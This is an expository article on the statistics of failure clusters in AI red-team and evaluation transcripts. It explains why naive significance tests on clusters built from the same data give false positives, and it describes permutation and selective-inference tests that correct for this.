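# Significance tests for failure clusters found in red-team transcripts

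## What failure clusters are and what it means to call one real

A failure cluster is a set of test conversations that a clustering algorithm has grouped because their texts are similar, and that an evaluator interprets as one kind of failure by an AI model. Evaluators build these clusters because testing now produces more text than people can read. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, such as by coaxing it into insults or dangerous instructions. Each attempt leaves a transcript, which records the tester's input and the model's output in one conversation or agent run. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an exercise in which agents running on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles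 and left 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

A pass rate measures how often a model fails, but not why. To explain the failures, evaluators group them into clusters and list each cluster as a named failure mode with a count. Developers use these lists to decide what to fix. Some evaluators also report a significance test computed on the same data they clustered. *FailureScope* (2026) does this for clusters of benchmark tasks, grouped mainly by which language models fail them. The conclusions such a test can support depend on how the clusters were formed and on what it means to call a failure mode real.

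### From transcripts to named failure modes

The basic procedure has not changed since at least 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot that ran on DeepMind's Gopher model, then used a classifier to find the offensive replies. It flagged replies to 18,444 of the questions, about 3.7%. To understand why the chatbot failed, the team turned each of those questions into a list of numbers, grouped the questions into 100 clusters, and concluded that the clusters "reveal specific failure modes".

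Every later version begins with transcripts and verdicts. A verdict is a decision by a person, a program or a judge model (a language model used for this purpose) that a transcript is or is not a failure. In many recent pipelines, the judge model also describes what went wrong, and the algorithm clusters these descriptions without seeing the transcripts. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), a test of AI agents on long biological data analyses, used a judge model to narrate each failed attempt and then rewrite the narrative without reference to the particular task. The rewriting was meant to help group attempts by how they failed, because two agents working on the same gene data will produce similar text even if they go wrong in different ways.

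The next step is to compute an embedding for each text, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. The embedding model in *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents on real labour-market jobs, returns 3,072 numbers for each text. Shaked and Nagisetty used the same model and then cut the lists down to five numbers with UMAP, a method that discards most of the dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours near. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) justifies this step on the grounds that UMAP can make clusters more compact and better separated. This helps in finding groups, but it also makes the separation harder to use as evidence that the groups are real.

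Most clustering uses one of three families of algorithm. One is k-means, which needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every transcript ends up in a cluster, including outliers. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, applies k-means to summaries of conversations and then arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy.

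Hierarchical clustering, in its usual bottom-up form, starts with each transcript as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, and the analyst chooses the height at which to cut it. Cutting higher gives fewer, larger clusters.

Density-based clustering groups points that lie close together and leaves the rest unassigned. HDBSCAN, the common choice in 2026, takes a minimum cluster size as input instead of a number of clusters. With a minimum of 60, Shaked and Nagisetty got 15 clusters that held 54% of the failed attempts. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in AI scribes (software that drafts medical notes), used a minimum of 10 and got 17 clusters. Leaving points out makes the clusters cleaner, but the named failure modes may then cover only half of the failures.

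Finally, a language model names each cluster, usually from a handful of its most typical members. For *OmicsBench*, the naming model received the eight descriptions nearest the centre of each cluster, plus three from its boundary for contrast, and Shaked and Nagisetty edited the names by hand. A name such as "Answer written from memory without opening the data" is therefore based on eight attempts out of at least sixty. Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a tool for studying agent transcripts, now offers a ready-made version of the whole routine, in which a judge model sorts failures into common categories and keeps splitting each category until it is specific enough to act on.

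### Sixteen clusters from 700 descriptions

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents its choices well enough to serve as the running example. It measured how much performance language models lose when two of them must cooperate. It gave each of two copies of a model half of a puzzle, let them exchange messages, and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had the whole puzzle. It tested eleven models on 32 puzzles from three families, which were spatial puzzles (such as mazes), relational puzzles (such as questions about graphs), and constraint puzzles (such as seating plans).

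To find out what went wrong in failed conversations, the team had the model gpt-4o-mini describe each failure in its own words, under a neutral prompt that listed no candidate failure types. This gave 700 descriptions. The embedding was an old and simple one, TF-IDF, which gives each description one number for every word and every two-word phrase. In its basic form the number is

weight = (times the phrase occurs in this description) × log(N / number of descriptions that contain it),

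where N is the total number of descriptions, here 700. A word that occurs in all 700 gets weight zero, since log 1 = 0. A word that occurs once in this description and in only seven descriptions altogether gets log 100, about 4.6. Sun and colleagues then ran k-means with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths, so that a long description and a short one in the same vocabulary count as close.

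They set k at 16 because it was the smallest number at which a single puzzle family dominated every cluster. Beyond 16, they report, further splits only divided one type of task more finely. Gpt-4o-mini then named the clusters under a rule that banned vague words such as "verify" and "communicate". (One name breaks the rule.) The result, in order of size:

| Descriptions | Cluster name | Family | Most common puzzle |
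|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | moved without confirming layout | spatial | cube |
| 78 | stated incomplete attribute info | relational | attrcombo |
| 64 | stated incorrect counts without confirmation | relational | graphattr |
| 56 | confirmed incorrect paths without checking | relational | treesum |
| 49 | failed to verify triangle existence | relational | trianglecount |
| 48 | failed to confirm wall layout | spatial | geomaze |
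| 37 | proposed order without full analysis | constraint | order |
| 34 | stated incorrect availability times | constraint | seating |
| 33 | failed to clarify conflict constraints | constraint | meetingmatrix |
| 33 | stated status without confirmation | spatial | floodfill |
| 32 | failed weight confirmation | relational | graph |
| 30 | ignored blocked cells in path | spatial | timedpath |
| 29 | assumed correct mappings without checking | constraint | cipherdecode |
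| 25 | failed capacity check before assignment | constraint | binpack |
| 24 | assumed incorrect word fit | constraint | crossword |
| 19 | assumed pairs without validation | spatial | numberlink |

Each of the sixteen clusters has a different most common puzzle. The algorithm may largely have sorted the descriptions by puzzle, because TF-IDF gives its largest weights to terms like "walls" in descriptions of failed mazes and "words" in descriptions of failed crosswords. Each puzzle may also provoke its own kind of breakdown. But the match between clusters and puzzle families can't count as a finding, because k was chosen to produce it.

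A failure cluster is only a list of transcripts that an algorithm grouped together. Sun and colleagues put little weight on their clusters and report no significance test on them. They read the clusters' sixteen names, grouped them into four stages at which a conversation can break down (making claims without a source, failing to ask the partner, failing to combine the two halves, failing to recheck the answer), and wrote a separate judge prompt for each stage. Those prompts are failure categories, which are written definitions or classifiers, fixed in advance, that can be used to decide whether any new transcript belongs to a kind of failure.

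### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which states that there is no difference between the things being compared. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 200 requests in English and 200 in Welsh, and counts the unsafe answers. The null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is the same in both languages. The model gives 20 unsafe answers in English (10%) and 34 in Welsh (17%). Chance alone could produce some gap, because the model's answers vary from run to run and a different set of 200 requests could give a different count.

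The p-value here is about 0.04, which means that if the null hypothesis were true and the two true rates were equal, about 4% of repetitions of the whole exercise would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the rates are equal. By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error. A valid test at the 0.05 threshold makes this error 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, but that guarantee applies to each test separately. Sixteen clusters make 120 pairs, so an evaluator who compared every pair on one feature should expect about six false rejections even if the test were valid and no two clusters differed.

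Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. If the true failure rates were 10% and 15%, the test would detect the difference only about one time in three with 200 requests per language, but more than nine times in ten with 1,000. A nonsignificant result may therefore mean only that the sample was small. With very large samples, even trivial differences can be significant. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which compares more than 250,000 user turns, emphasizes the size of the differences for this reason.

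The evaluator in the example chose the two languages before any answer came in. All of the numbers above depend on that.

### Five claims

"This failure mode is real" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next.

1. The average features of the transcripts in the cluster differ from those of another group.
2. The cluster is a separate group and not a slice of a continuum.
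3. Failures are more frequent in it than elsewhere.
4. It recurs in new transcripts.
5. It belongs to the model, and not to the judge or the testers.

A significance test that compares the features of two clusters addresses claim 1 only. The usual tool is a t-test, whose null hypothesis, in the words of the primer in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), is that "the two group means are equal". For clusters A and B this can be written as follows. Let μᵢ be the feature value that transcript i would have on average, with chance variation removed. The null hypothesis is then

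average of μᵢ over the transcripts in A = average of μᵢ over the transcripts in B.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, use the same comparison as one of their three main examples. In their single-cell biology version, researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then ask which genes differ between the clusters. The ordinary test is invalid there even for claim 1, because it uses the same data to choose the groups and to test them, known as double dipping. A corrected test still concerns only the averages of the particular transcripts in A and B. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a valid contrast between two selected clusters does not automatically apply to hidden types in the population they came from.

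Claim 2, separateness, can fail while claim 1 holds. Take attacks in which the tester repeats a refused request, anywhere from once to forty times. An algorithm asked for two clusters might return the short conversations and the long ones. Their average lengths differ, and would differ again if the test were run again, yet there is no gap between the groups, and a conversation with twenty repetitions could have been put in either. As Bi and colleagues write, a partition is "not proof that nature is divided into types". Evaluators often use plots and compactness scores to support claim 2. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) set out to validate the idea that failures of language-model workflows form recurring patterns. It plotted the failures of its own system and of a baseline in two dimensions, and reported silhouette scores of 0.42 and 0.11 respectively. (The silhouette score runs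 from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one.) These scores show that its own system's failures fell into tighter clumps than the baseline's, but supporting claim 2 would also require the score that the same procedure gives on data with no groups in it.

Claim 3 is about rates, and calculating a rate requires data on successes as well as failures. The 700 descriptions of Sun and colleagues contain no successful conversations, and neither do the 18,444 questions that Perez and colleagues clustered. The largest cluster, with 109 descriptions, may be that large because models often fail in that way, or because gpt-4o-mini describes those failures in unusually uniform language. In *OmicsBench*, writing the answer from memory makes up half of Grok 4.3's clustered failures, against at most 7% for any other model, but this share does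 not show how often Grok fails that way per attempt. *UpBench* clusters the criteria graders use to mark the work, rather than the failures, and then counts how often agents fail the criteria in each cluster, so its data include both passes and failures. Even then, distinct features do not establish a raised failure rate. Bi and colleagues note that clusters that differ in their features need not differ in any outcome that matters.

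Claim 4, recurrence, requires a way to decide whether a new transcript belongs to the failure mode, and a list of old transcripts does not provide one. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for model weaknesses, therefore treats a dense cluster as a candidate failure mode that may mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. *ProbeAgent* (2026) leaves a group unresolved unless a judge model finds that the written description fits every failure in the group and none of the nearest failures outside it. A description that passes can then be tested on new failures. This check can be hard to pass because clusters often do not match definitions. In *One note in three*, each error already had a category from an earlier pass, and a cluster would inherit a category if at least 60% of its members shared it. No cluster qualified, as the highest agreement was 53% and the median was 30%.

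Sun and colleagues also ran new conversations after adding instructions aimed at the four stages to the models' prompts, and recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the lost performance. This supports the four stages as a description of what goes wrong. The experiment did not involve the sixteen clusters, so it did not test whether they recur.

Claim 5 concerns whose failure the cluster captures. Shaked and Nagisetty set aside three of their 15 clusters because none of the three captured a failure of the agents. Two of these, with 221 and 158 attempts, consisted of tool outages. The third combined attempts that ran out of time with attempts at a single task that used the wrong version of a genome. A broken tool leaves nearly the same text in every transcript it affects, so an outage cluster could easily satisfy claims 1 to 3, and also claim 4 until someone repairs the tool.

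The testers can influence the clusters just as strongly. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Any clustering of those questions would find a large group about invisibility. The chatbot did answer such questions badly, but the size of the group reflects how often the attacker asked them. The judge may also distort the clusters. Perez and colleagues caution that a flawed classifier can produce many false positives, and recommend that evaluators then use it only to propose candidates for further checking. In the study of Sun and colleagues, a single model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote all 700 descriptions and named all sixteen clusters, and it was also one of the eleven models under test.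 Four human annotators checked the study's automated verdicts on the four stages in 100 conversations, and agreed with them moderately to substantially, but Sun and colleagues report no similar check of the descriptions from which the clusters came.

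## Why ordinary tests find differences between clusters of pure noise

An evaluator who compares English with Welsh requests chooses the groups before looking at the data, whereas a clustering algorithm uses the data to make its groups as distinct as possible. An ordinary test on the same data will therefore usually find a difference between the clusters, even when the data contain no real groups.

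### One group cut in half

Suppose we send a model the same request 100 times and measure one feature of each reply, such as its length. We scale the values so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1, and we assume they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The replies differ only by chance, so they form a single group. If we run k-means with two clusters, it will split the replies very near zero, because that split makes the two clusters as compact as possible. About 50 replies will fall on each side.

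The average of the upper half is √(2/π), about 0.80, and that of the lower half about −0.80. Within each half the standard deviation is √(1 − 2/π), about 0.60. A t-test divides the gap between the averages by its standard error, which is the amount by which chance would typically move that gap:

t = (0.80 + 0.80) / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) = 1.60 / 0.12 ≈ 13.

When groups are chosen in advance, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 occurs by chance about 5% of the time. A t-statistic of 13 has a p-value of around 10⁻²³.

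Yet the null hypothesis, that the two clusters have the same average μᵢ, is true. Here μᵢ is the value reply i would have without chance variation, and every μᵢ is 0, so the averages are equal for any two groups of replies. If we sent the request another 100 times and gave each new reply the label of the old reply with the same number, the average values under the two labels would typically differ by about 0.2, in either direction. The gap of 1.60 arose because k-means sorted the first 100 values by their chance variation.

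The cut widens the gap between the averages from about 0.2 to 1.60. It also reduces the spread within each group from 1 to 0.60, which makes the standard error too small. More data does not help, because with 400 replies the gap is still 1.60 but the standard error halves, so t rises to about 26.

Using the same transcripts to form clusters and then to test for differences between them is called double dipping. The naive test is the ordinary test applied as if someone had defined the clusters in advance. Its p-value is based on imagined repetitions in which the same transcripts always form the same groups, but in a real repetition the algorithm would draw new groups around new noise. The valid methods construct different "reference experiments", as Bi and colleagues call them. Selective tests, for instance, count only the repetitions in which the algorithm returns the same clusters.

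### How often the naive test is wrong

Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022), in *Post-clustering difference testing*, simulated almost exactly this example. They drew 200 values from one normal distribution, split them in two by hierarchical clustering, ran a t-test, and repeated this 2,000 times. A valid test would have given p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but theirs were far too small.

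Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, used 2,000 data sets, each with 100 points of pure noise in two features instead of one. They cut each set into three clusters with average linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering that measures how close two clusters are by the average distance between their members. Then they picked a pair of clusters at random and tested whether the centres differed. The naive p-values were again far too small. Picking the pair at random doesn't prevent this, because the noise determined the positions of all three clusters.

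They found the same with real data. They took 600 immune cells of a single type, each described by 500 genes, and asked for three clusters. All three naive p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷. They then took 600 cells of three different types, and the clusters matched the types almost perfectly. All three naive p-values were again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so a reader could not have told from the p-values alone which data set contained three cell types.

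Neufeld and colleagues measured the error with 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 90% of repetitions. They generated 2,000 data sets of 200 observations with 20 features, split each in two with k-means, and computed the ordinary interval for the difference between the clusters on the first feature. When the data were pure noise, the interval contained the true difference, zero, only 37.0% of the time, so a test at the 10% threshold would falsely reject 63% of the time. The error rate would be higher if the first feature carried the whole false gap between the clusters, but k-means splits the data along a direction that mixes all 20 features, so the first carries only part of it. A test on the overall distance between the centres, like that of Gao and colleagues, measures the whole gap.

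The problem remains when evaluators cluster embeddings instead of raw measurements, as they usually do. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) took noise with 250 to 1,000 features and used a neural network they had already trained to reduce each observation to 128 numbers. They ran k-means on those numbers, then tested a randomly chosen original feature for a difference between clusters. The naive test exceeded its 5% error rate in every setting, with 10,000 trials per setting.

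In one real example, Hivert and colleagues took penguins of one species and one sex, asked for three clusters, and compared each pair of clusters on four body measurements. Nine of the twelve t-tests were significant. Some of these differences in average size may be genuine, because a large penguin stays large, even if the birds, like the short and long conversations, form one continuum. Transcripts raise the same ambiguity. If the 100 replies answer 100 different requests, some of the variation in length will persist when the evaluator reruns the requests and some will not, and the naive test cannot separate the two.

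### Why the error shrinks when the groups are real

Neufeld and colleagues also simulated data with two true groups, of 80 and 120 observations, whose averages differed on five of the 20 features. The ordinary 90% interval contained the true value 85.8% of the time when the averages differed by 2 standard deviations on each of those five features, and 90.6% of the time when they differed by 4.

At the medium and strong settings, noise no longer determines which group most observations join. The two centres are about 4.5 standard deviations apart at the medium setting, and noise carries only about one observation in eighty past the midpoint. At the strong setting, it carries practically none. K-means then returns the same two groups in nearly every repetition, so the naive test's assumption that group membership was fixed beforehand becomes appropriate.

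The naive test is trustworthy when the groups are so distinct that nobody doubts them, but an evaluator usually runs it to find out whether they are distinct. Even when the true groups are well separated, the test can fail if the algorithm is set to produce too many clusters. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which, when k-means split one true group in two, the naive test found a significant difference between the two pieces at least 99% of the time. If any two of Sun and colleagues' sixteen clusters are halves of one kind of breakdown, a naive test would almost certainly have found a significant difference between them.

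### An old warning

Statisticians have long known about this problem. Neufeld and colleagues trace the worry to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote in 1949 that "we constantly take hints from the data" when choosing hypotheses to test on the same data. In 1992 Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community."

The term "double dipping" became familiar through neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reviewed all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. They found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis whose test was not independent of how the data had been selected, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may be small or the claim may rest on something else.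 But the distortion can also be very large. When they fed random numbers to a standard procedure for reading a person's task from brain activity, it identified the "task" more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The procedure picked out responsive locations using all the data and only afterwards divided the data into a training half and a test half.

According to Neufeld and colleagues, the introductory tutorial of Seurat, a popular package for single-cell data, still clusters cells and then tests genes on the same cells. They don't take this as a reason to stop exploring data, and cite John Tukey's 1969 question, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Clustering transcripts is likewise a good way to find possible failure patterns, but finding a pattern doesn't test whether it is real.

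### Which comparisons are circular

Some tests on clustered data are valid. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, reusing data does no harm if, under the null hypothesis, the result being tested is statistically independent of the selection criterion. In practice, a comparison between clusters is circular if the clusters could have changed had the quantity being tested come out differently by chance.

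A feature fails the check if it was used in the clustering or merely shares noise with it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B, selected locations where A exceeded a third condition D, and then tested A against B. The test should have given about 5 false positives in 100 runs but gave 20, because locations where noise raised the measurement of A were more likely to be selected. Testing reply length is similarly circular when the clusters are built from embeddings of the replies, even if length was not a separate input.

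An ordinary test can be valid for comparing failure rates between clusters. Suppose an evaluator writes 400 attack prompts, sorts them by their text into ten clusters of 40, and only then sends them to the model. The model fails on 60 of the 400 prompts (15%), but in one cluster it fails on 14 of 40 (35%). Because the clusters were formed before the model answered, chance variation in its answers can't have shaped them, so the test can treat them as fixed groups.

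The evaluator can then test the cluster by fixed-label shuffling. The evaluator keeps every prompt in its cluster, shuffles the 400 verdicts among the prompts at random, counts the failures that land in the cluster, and repeats the shuffle and count many thousands of times. If verdicts are unrelated to clusters, every arrangement of the 60 failures was equally likely, and the real one should look like a typical shuffle. On average, a shuffle puts 6 failures in the cluster. About 7 in 10,000 shuffles put 14 or more there, so the p-value is about 0.0007.

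One of the two remaining conditions is multiple testing. A cluster with 11 failures would have a p-value of 0.02 if the evaluator had named it in advance, but with ten clusters, at least one has 11 or more failures in about one shuffle in five. To correct for this, the evaluator should record the highest count in any cluster at each shuffle and compare the worst real cluster with those highest counts. (If the clusters differ in size, the evaluator should compare their p-values instead.) The cluster with 14 failures remains significant after this correction, with a p-value of at most 0.007. Its failure rate of 35% is still likely to be an overestimate, because the evaluator singled it out for having the highest rate. Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated this problem by simulating 100 candidates with identical true values, picking the one with the highest measurement, and computing the ordinary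 90% interval for it. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

The other condition is that the shuffled items are interchangeable. If the 400 prompts are 40 prompts in ten wordings each, the verdicts within a family of rewordings tend to agree, and shuffling them individually makes the p-value too small. The evaluator should then keep each family together when shuffling.

Shuffling the verdicts under fixed cluster labels is valid because the clustering would have returned the same clusters for any arrangement of the verdicts. This reasoning fails if the evaluator shuffles the features that formed the clusters. If the evaluator keeps the labels from the cut at zero and shuffles the lengths of the 100 replies, the gap between the two labels will typically be about 0.2, and no shuffle will come near the original 1.60. The p-value will be as small as the number of shuffles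 allows, although there is only one group. This happens because k-means chose the labels to fit the real lengths, not the shuffled ones. The permutation test in *FailureScope* shuffles clustered columns under fixed labels in this way. For a fair comparison, the evaluator would have to recluster each shuffled data set.

### When the verdict gets into the clusters

In most real pipelines, it is unclear whether the clustering uses the verdict. Information about the verdict most often enters through the model's reply. Suppose one request is sent 100 times to a model that complies with it 30% of the time, and the replies are embedded. Refusals tend to resemble each other, so splitting the replies into two clusters may well put the 70 refusals in one and the 30 compliant answers in the other. The failure rates are then 0% and 100%, and a test of the difference will give a tiny p-value, even though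 every attempt had the same 30% chance of failing. The clusters reproduce the verdicts and don't show which requests are dangerous.

Embedding only the tester's side of the conversation solves this for single questions but only partly solves it for longer exchanges, because the tester's later messages depend on the model's replies. Testers rephrase a request after a refusal, and ask for more detail or stop after a success. Only text that existed before the model's first reply is safe to embed. The failure descriptions used in many recent pipelines are the least safe, because a judge model writes them with access to the outcome.

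Evaluators may also cluster on the verdicts themselves, grouping tasks by how often, or for which models, they end in failure. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 50% on each of 200 tasks, and each task is run nine times. If the tasks with five or more failures go in one cluster and the rest in another, the expected failure rates are about 64% and 36%, on roughly 900 runs each. The gap is about twelve standard errors, even though every task has the same true failure rate.

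Akgün and colleagues studied this problem in economic forecasting. They compared two forecasters over 80 units, such as countries, grouped the units by how much more accurate one forecaster had been than the other, and tested the groups on the same record. When the forecasters were equally good for every unit, this naive test at the 5% threshold still found a difference in 82% to 100% of simulations, and the rate rose as the record grew longer. With groups fixed in advance, the same test gave a false positive 5% to 6% of the time. They also compared thirteen methods with a simple benchmark on real exchange-rate forecasts for 86 currencies. The naive test found differences for all thirteen, including four that did not differ significantly from the benchmark in overall accuracy. The corrected tests supported few of the differences between clusters.

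Testing verdicts from a source that the clustering did not use avoids this circularity. *FailureScope* also rebuilds its clusters with one model left out and then examines how that model fails within them. If the model's failures concentrate in some clusters, the clustering did not create that pattern, because it did not use the model's verdicts.

A related error arises when an evaluator groups tasks by failure rate and then checks whether a repair worked. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the less active ones became more active. In the example of the 200 tasks, suppose the developers change nothing and the evaluator reruns the worse cluster. Its failure rate will fall from 64% to about 50%, and the "repair" will seem to have lowered it by 14 points.

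### When there are only failures

Many evaluators discard the successes before clustering. Every remaining transcript then has the same verdict, so the clusters can't simply group transcripts by verdict, but evaluators also can't compare verdicts between clusters. They can only test whether the clusters differ in the same features that were used to form them.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares ways of finding failure patterns with and without a model's successes. In one, GPT-4o receives all the questions the model got wrong and describes what they have in common. In another, GPT-4o also receives the questions the model got right and describes how the two sets differ. Only the second method can show that a pattern is just as common among the successes.

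The number of clusters is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *ProbeLLM* reports that models with higher error rates have more failure clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, and concludes that the count is a meaningful signal of how diverse a model's failures are. That may be right, but a higher error rate also gives the algorithm more failures to cluster, and with a fixed minimum cluster size it can find more clusters simply because it has more points. Drawing the same number of failures from each model before clustering would help separate the two explanations.

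Perez and colleagues could have made the comparison with little extra work, because they had a verdict on the reply to every question, not only the ones they clustered. If they had clustered the whole set by the text of the questions alone, they could have compared each cluster's failure rate with the overall rate. Shuffling the verdicts while keeping the cluster labels fixed would then have been a valid test of whether the offensive replies were concentrated in some clusters.

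## Selective tests that account for the clustering

A selective test compares the gap between two clusters with the gaps that would appear by chance when the algorithm returns those same two clusters, whereas a naive test compares it with the chance gaps between groups fixed in advance. K-means finds a gap of about 1.6 in 100 pure-noise values nearly every time, so a gap of 1.6 is not unusual under a selective test. Gao and colleagues showed how to compute such a test exactly for hierarchical clustering, and most later methods adapt theirs.

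### Counting only the repetitions that return the same clusters

The model of Gao and colleagues describes each transcript by q numbers, each a true value plus normally distributed noise. The noise is independent from one number to the next and has the same variance σ² everywhere, which the analyst must know. (Text embeddings may break every part of this model, for reasons given in the next section.) The null hypothesis is the one behind claim 1, that clusters A and B have the same average μᵢ, where μᵢ now stands for the q true values of transcript i.

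Suppose the null hypothesis is true and we repeat the clustering and the test many times, with fresh noise each time. In most repetitions the algorithm returns clusters other than A and B, and we discard those. The selective type I error rate is the share of the remaining repetitions in which the test rejects the null hypothesis. A valid selective test at the 5% threshold keeps this share to at most 5% for any pair of groups the algorithm might return.

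The natural p-value would be the proportion of those remaining repetitions in which the gap is at least as large as the one observed. Nobody can compute it, because the algorithm's chance of returning A and B depends on true values that the null hypothesis leaves open, such as how the transcripts in A differ from one another. Gao and colleagues get around this by dividing the data into three parts:

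1. the length of the gap between the centres of A and B;
2. the direction of that gap;
3. everything else, including the positions of transcripts around their own centres and all the other clusters.

Under the model and the null hypothesis, the length, direction and remainder are statistically independent. The test fixes the direction and remainder at their observed values, so only the length is random. This extra conditioning does not invalidate the test, because if the error rate is 5% within every set of repetitions that share a direction and remainder, it is also 5% over all those sets combined.

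Each possible gap between the centres of A and B corresponds to one hypothetical data set. The analyst builds it by sliding A and B along the line through their centres, keeping the shape of each, until the centres are that far apart. The larger cluster moves less, so that the joint centre of the two stays where it was, and the other clusters do not move. The truncation set consists of all the gaps at which the algorithm would still return A and B. In an illustration by Gao and colleagues, the observed gap was 4. The algorithm still returned the same two clusters at a gap of 8 but not at a gap of 0, and the truncation set was every gap from 2.8 upwards.

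For groups fixed in advance, with n_A and n_B members, the gap would follow a scaled chi distribution:

gap = σ × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B) × χ_q,

where χ_q is the length of a list of q independent standard normal numbers. The selective test keeps only the part of this distribution that lies in the truncation set:

p = P(gap is in the set and at least as large as observed) / P(gap is in the set).

### A worked example with two features

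Suppose 100 transcripts have two features each, the noise variance is 1, and the algorithm returns two clusters of 50 whose centres are 1.6 apart. The scale factor is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. For two features, the chi distribution gives a probability of exp(−g²/0.08) that fixed groups would have a gap of at least g. The naive p-value is therefore exp(−32), or about 10⁻¹⁴.

If the truncation set contains every gap from a upwards, the selective p-value is

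p = exp(−(1.6² − a²)/0.08).

The result depends heavily on a. The values of a in this table are illustrative:

| Truncation set starts at | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 (the naive test) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.4 | 0.0006 |
| 1.55 | 0.14 |

In practice, the transcripts closest to the dividing line determine where the set starts. As the two clusters slide together, the nearest transcript crosses the line first, and k-means then returns different clusters. If the 100 transcripts form one round cloud, the line runs through its densest part, and the nearest transcript is typically only about 0.01 away. The clusters can then slide together by only 0.02 or 0.03 before they change, so a is near 1.575 and p is near 0.4. The set would start at 0.9 only if an empty strip about 0.7 wide separated the clusters. The evidence against the null hypothesis therefore comes largely from how empty the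 space between the clusters is, even though the hypothesis concerns only averages.

### Finding the truncation set

Hierarchical clustering lets an analyst find the truncation set without reclustering the data at every possible gap. Every merge that built a cluster joined two pieces of that cluster, and changing the gap slides whole clusters, so the distances within each one stay the same. The algorithm will therefore repeat its merges unless the sliding brings pieces of two different clusters so close that they merge first. With squared distances and several common linkages, including average linkage, each condition that rules this out is a quadratic inequality in the gap. The number of inequalities grows with the square of the number of transcripts, which a computer can handle for thousands of transcripts.

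Other algorithms lack this shortcut, as does complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two most distant members. For these, Gao and colleagues simulate many gaps near the observed one, recluster the data at each, and compute a weighted p-value from the draws that return A and B. In principle this works with any clustering program, but the program must rerun for every draw, and their own simulations used 2,000 draws per p-value.

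The selective test distinguished their two sets of immune cells, which the naive test could not do. For the cells of a single type, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For the cells of three types, the largest was 5 × 10⁻²⁸.

A selective test's guarantee covers only the choices included in its condition. Gao and colleagues take the number of clusters as given, and with three or more clusters they pick the pair to test at random. An evaluator who tries several numbers of clusters, keeps the most interpretable result and then tests the two clusters that look most different has used the data to make two choices that their test does not account for. Neufeld and colleagues write that selective tests can rarely correct for informal, unrecorded exploration, because the analyst must state exactly which data sets would have led to the same choice. Sun and colleagues recorded a rule for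 choosing 16 clusters, but a valid selective test would have to include that rule in its condition.

### Fixing the whole path of k-means

Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extended the method to k-means, which many evaluators use. K-means updates its assignments at each iteration, so it can reach the same final clusters through many different sequences of assignments, possibly exponentially many. Chen and Witten therefore count only repetitions in which the algorithm starts from the same randomly drawn observations and every observation has the same assignment at every iteration.

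Each assignment means only that an observation is closer to one centre than to the others. As two clusters move closer together or farther apart, the squared distances to the centres change as quadratic functions of the gap, so the truncation set again consists of the gaps that satisfy a list of quadratic inequalities. With 700 descriptions, 16 clusters and 20 iterations, there would be about 235,000 inequalities. In one simulated example, the observed gap was 4.37 and the truncation set started at 3.59.

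Chen and Witten also tried the test on 1,500 images of handwritten zeros, which k-means split into six clusters. Every naive p-value was extremely small. Most selective p-values were moderate, but a few were small, mainly for pairs of clusters whose average images looked clearly different. Those rejections may well be correct, since people write zeros in different ways and the null hypothesis is that two clusters have the same average pixel values. They do not show that the images contain more than one digit. Two clusters of transcripts can likewise differ in average wording and still record the same kind of failure.

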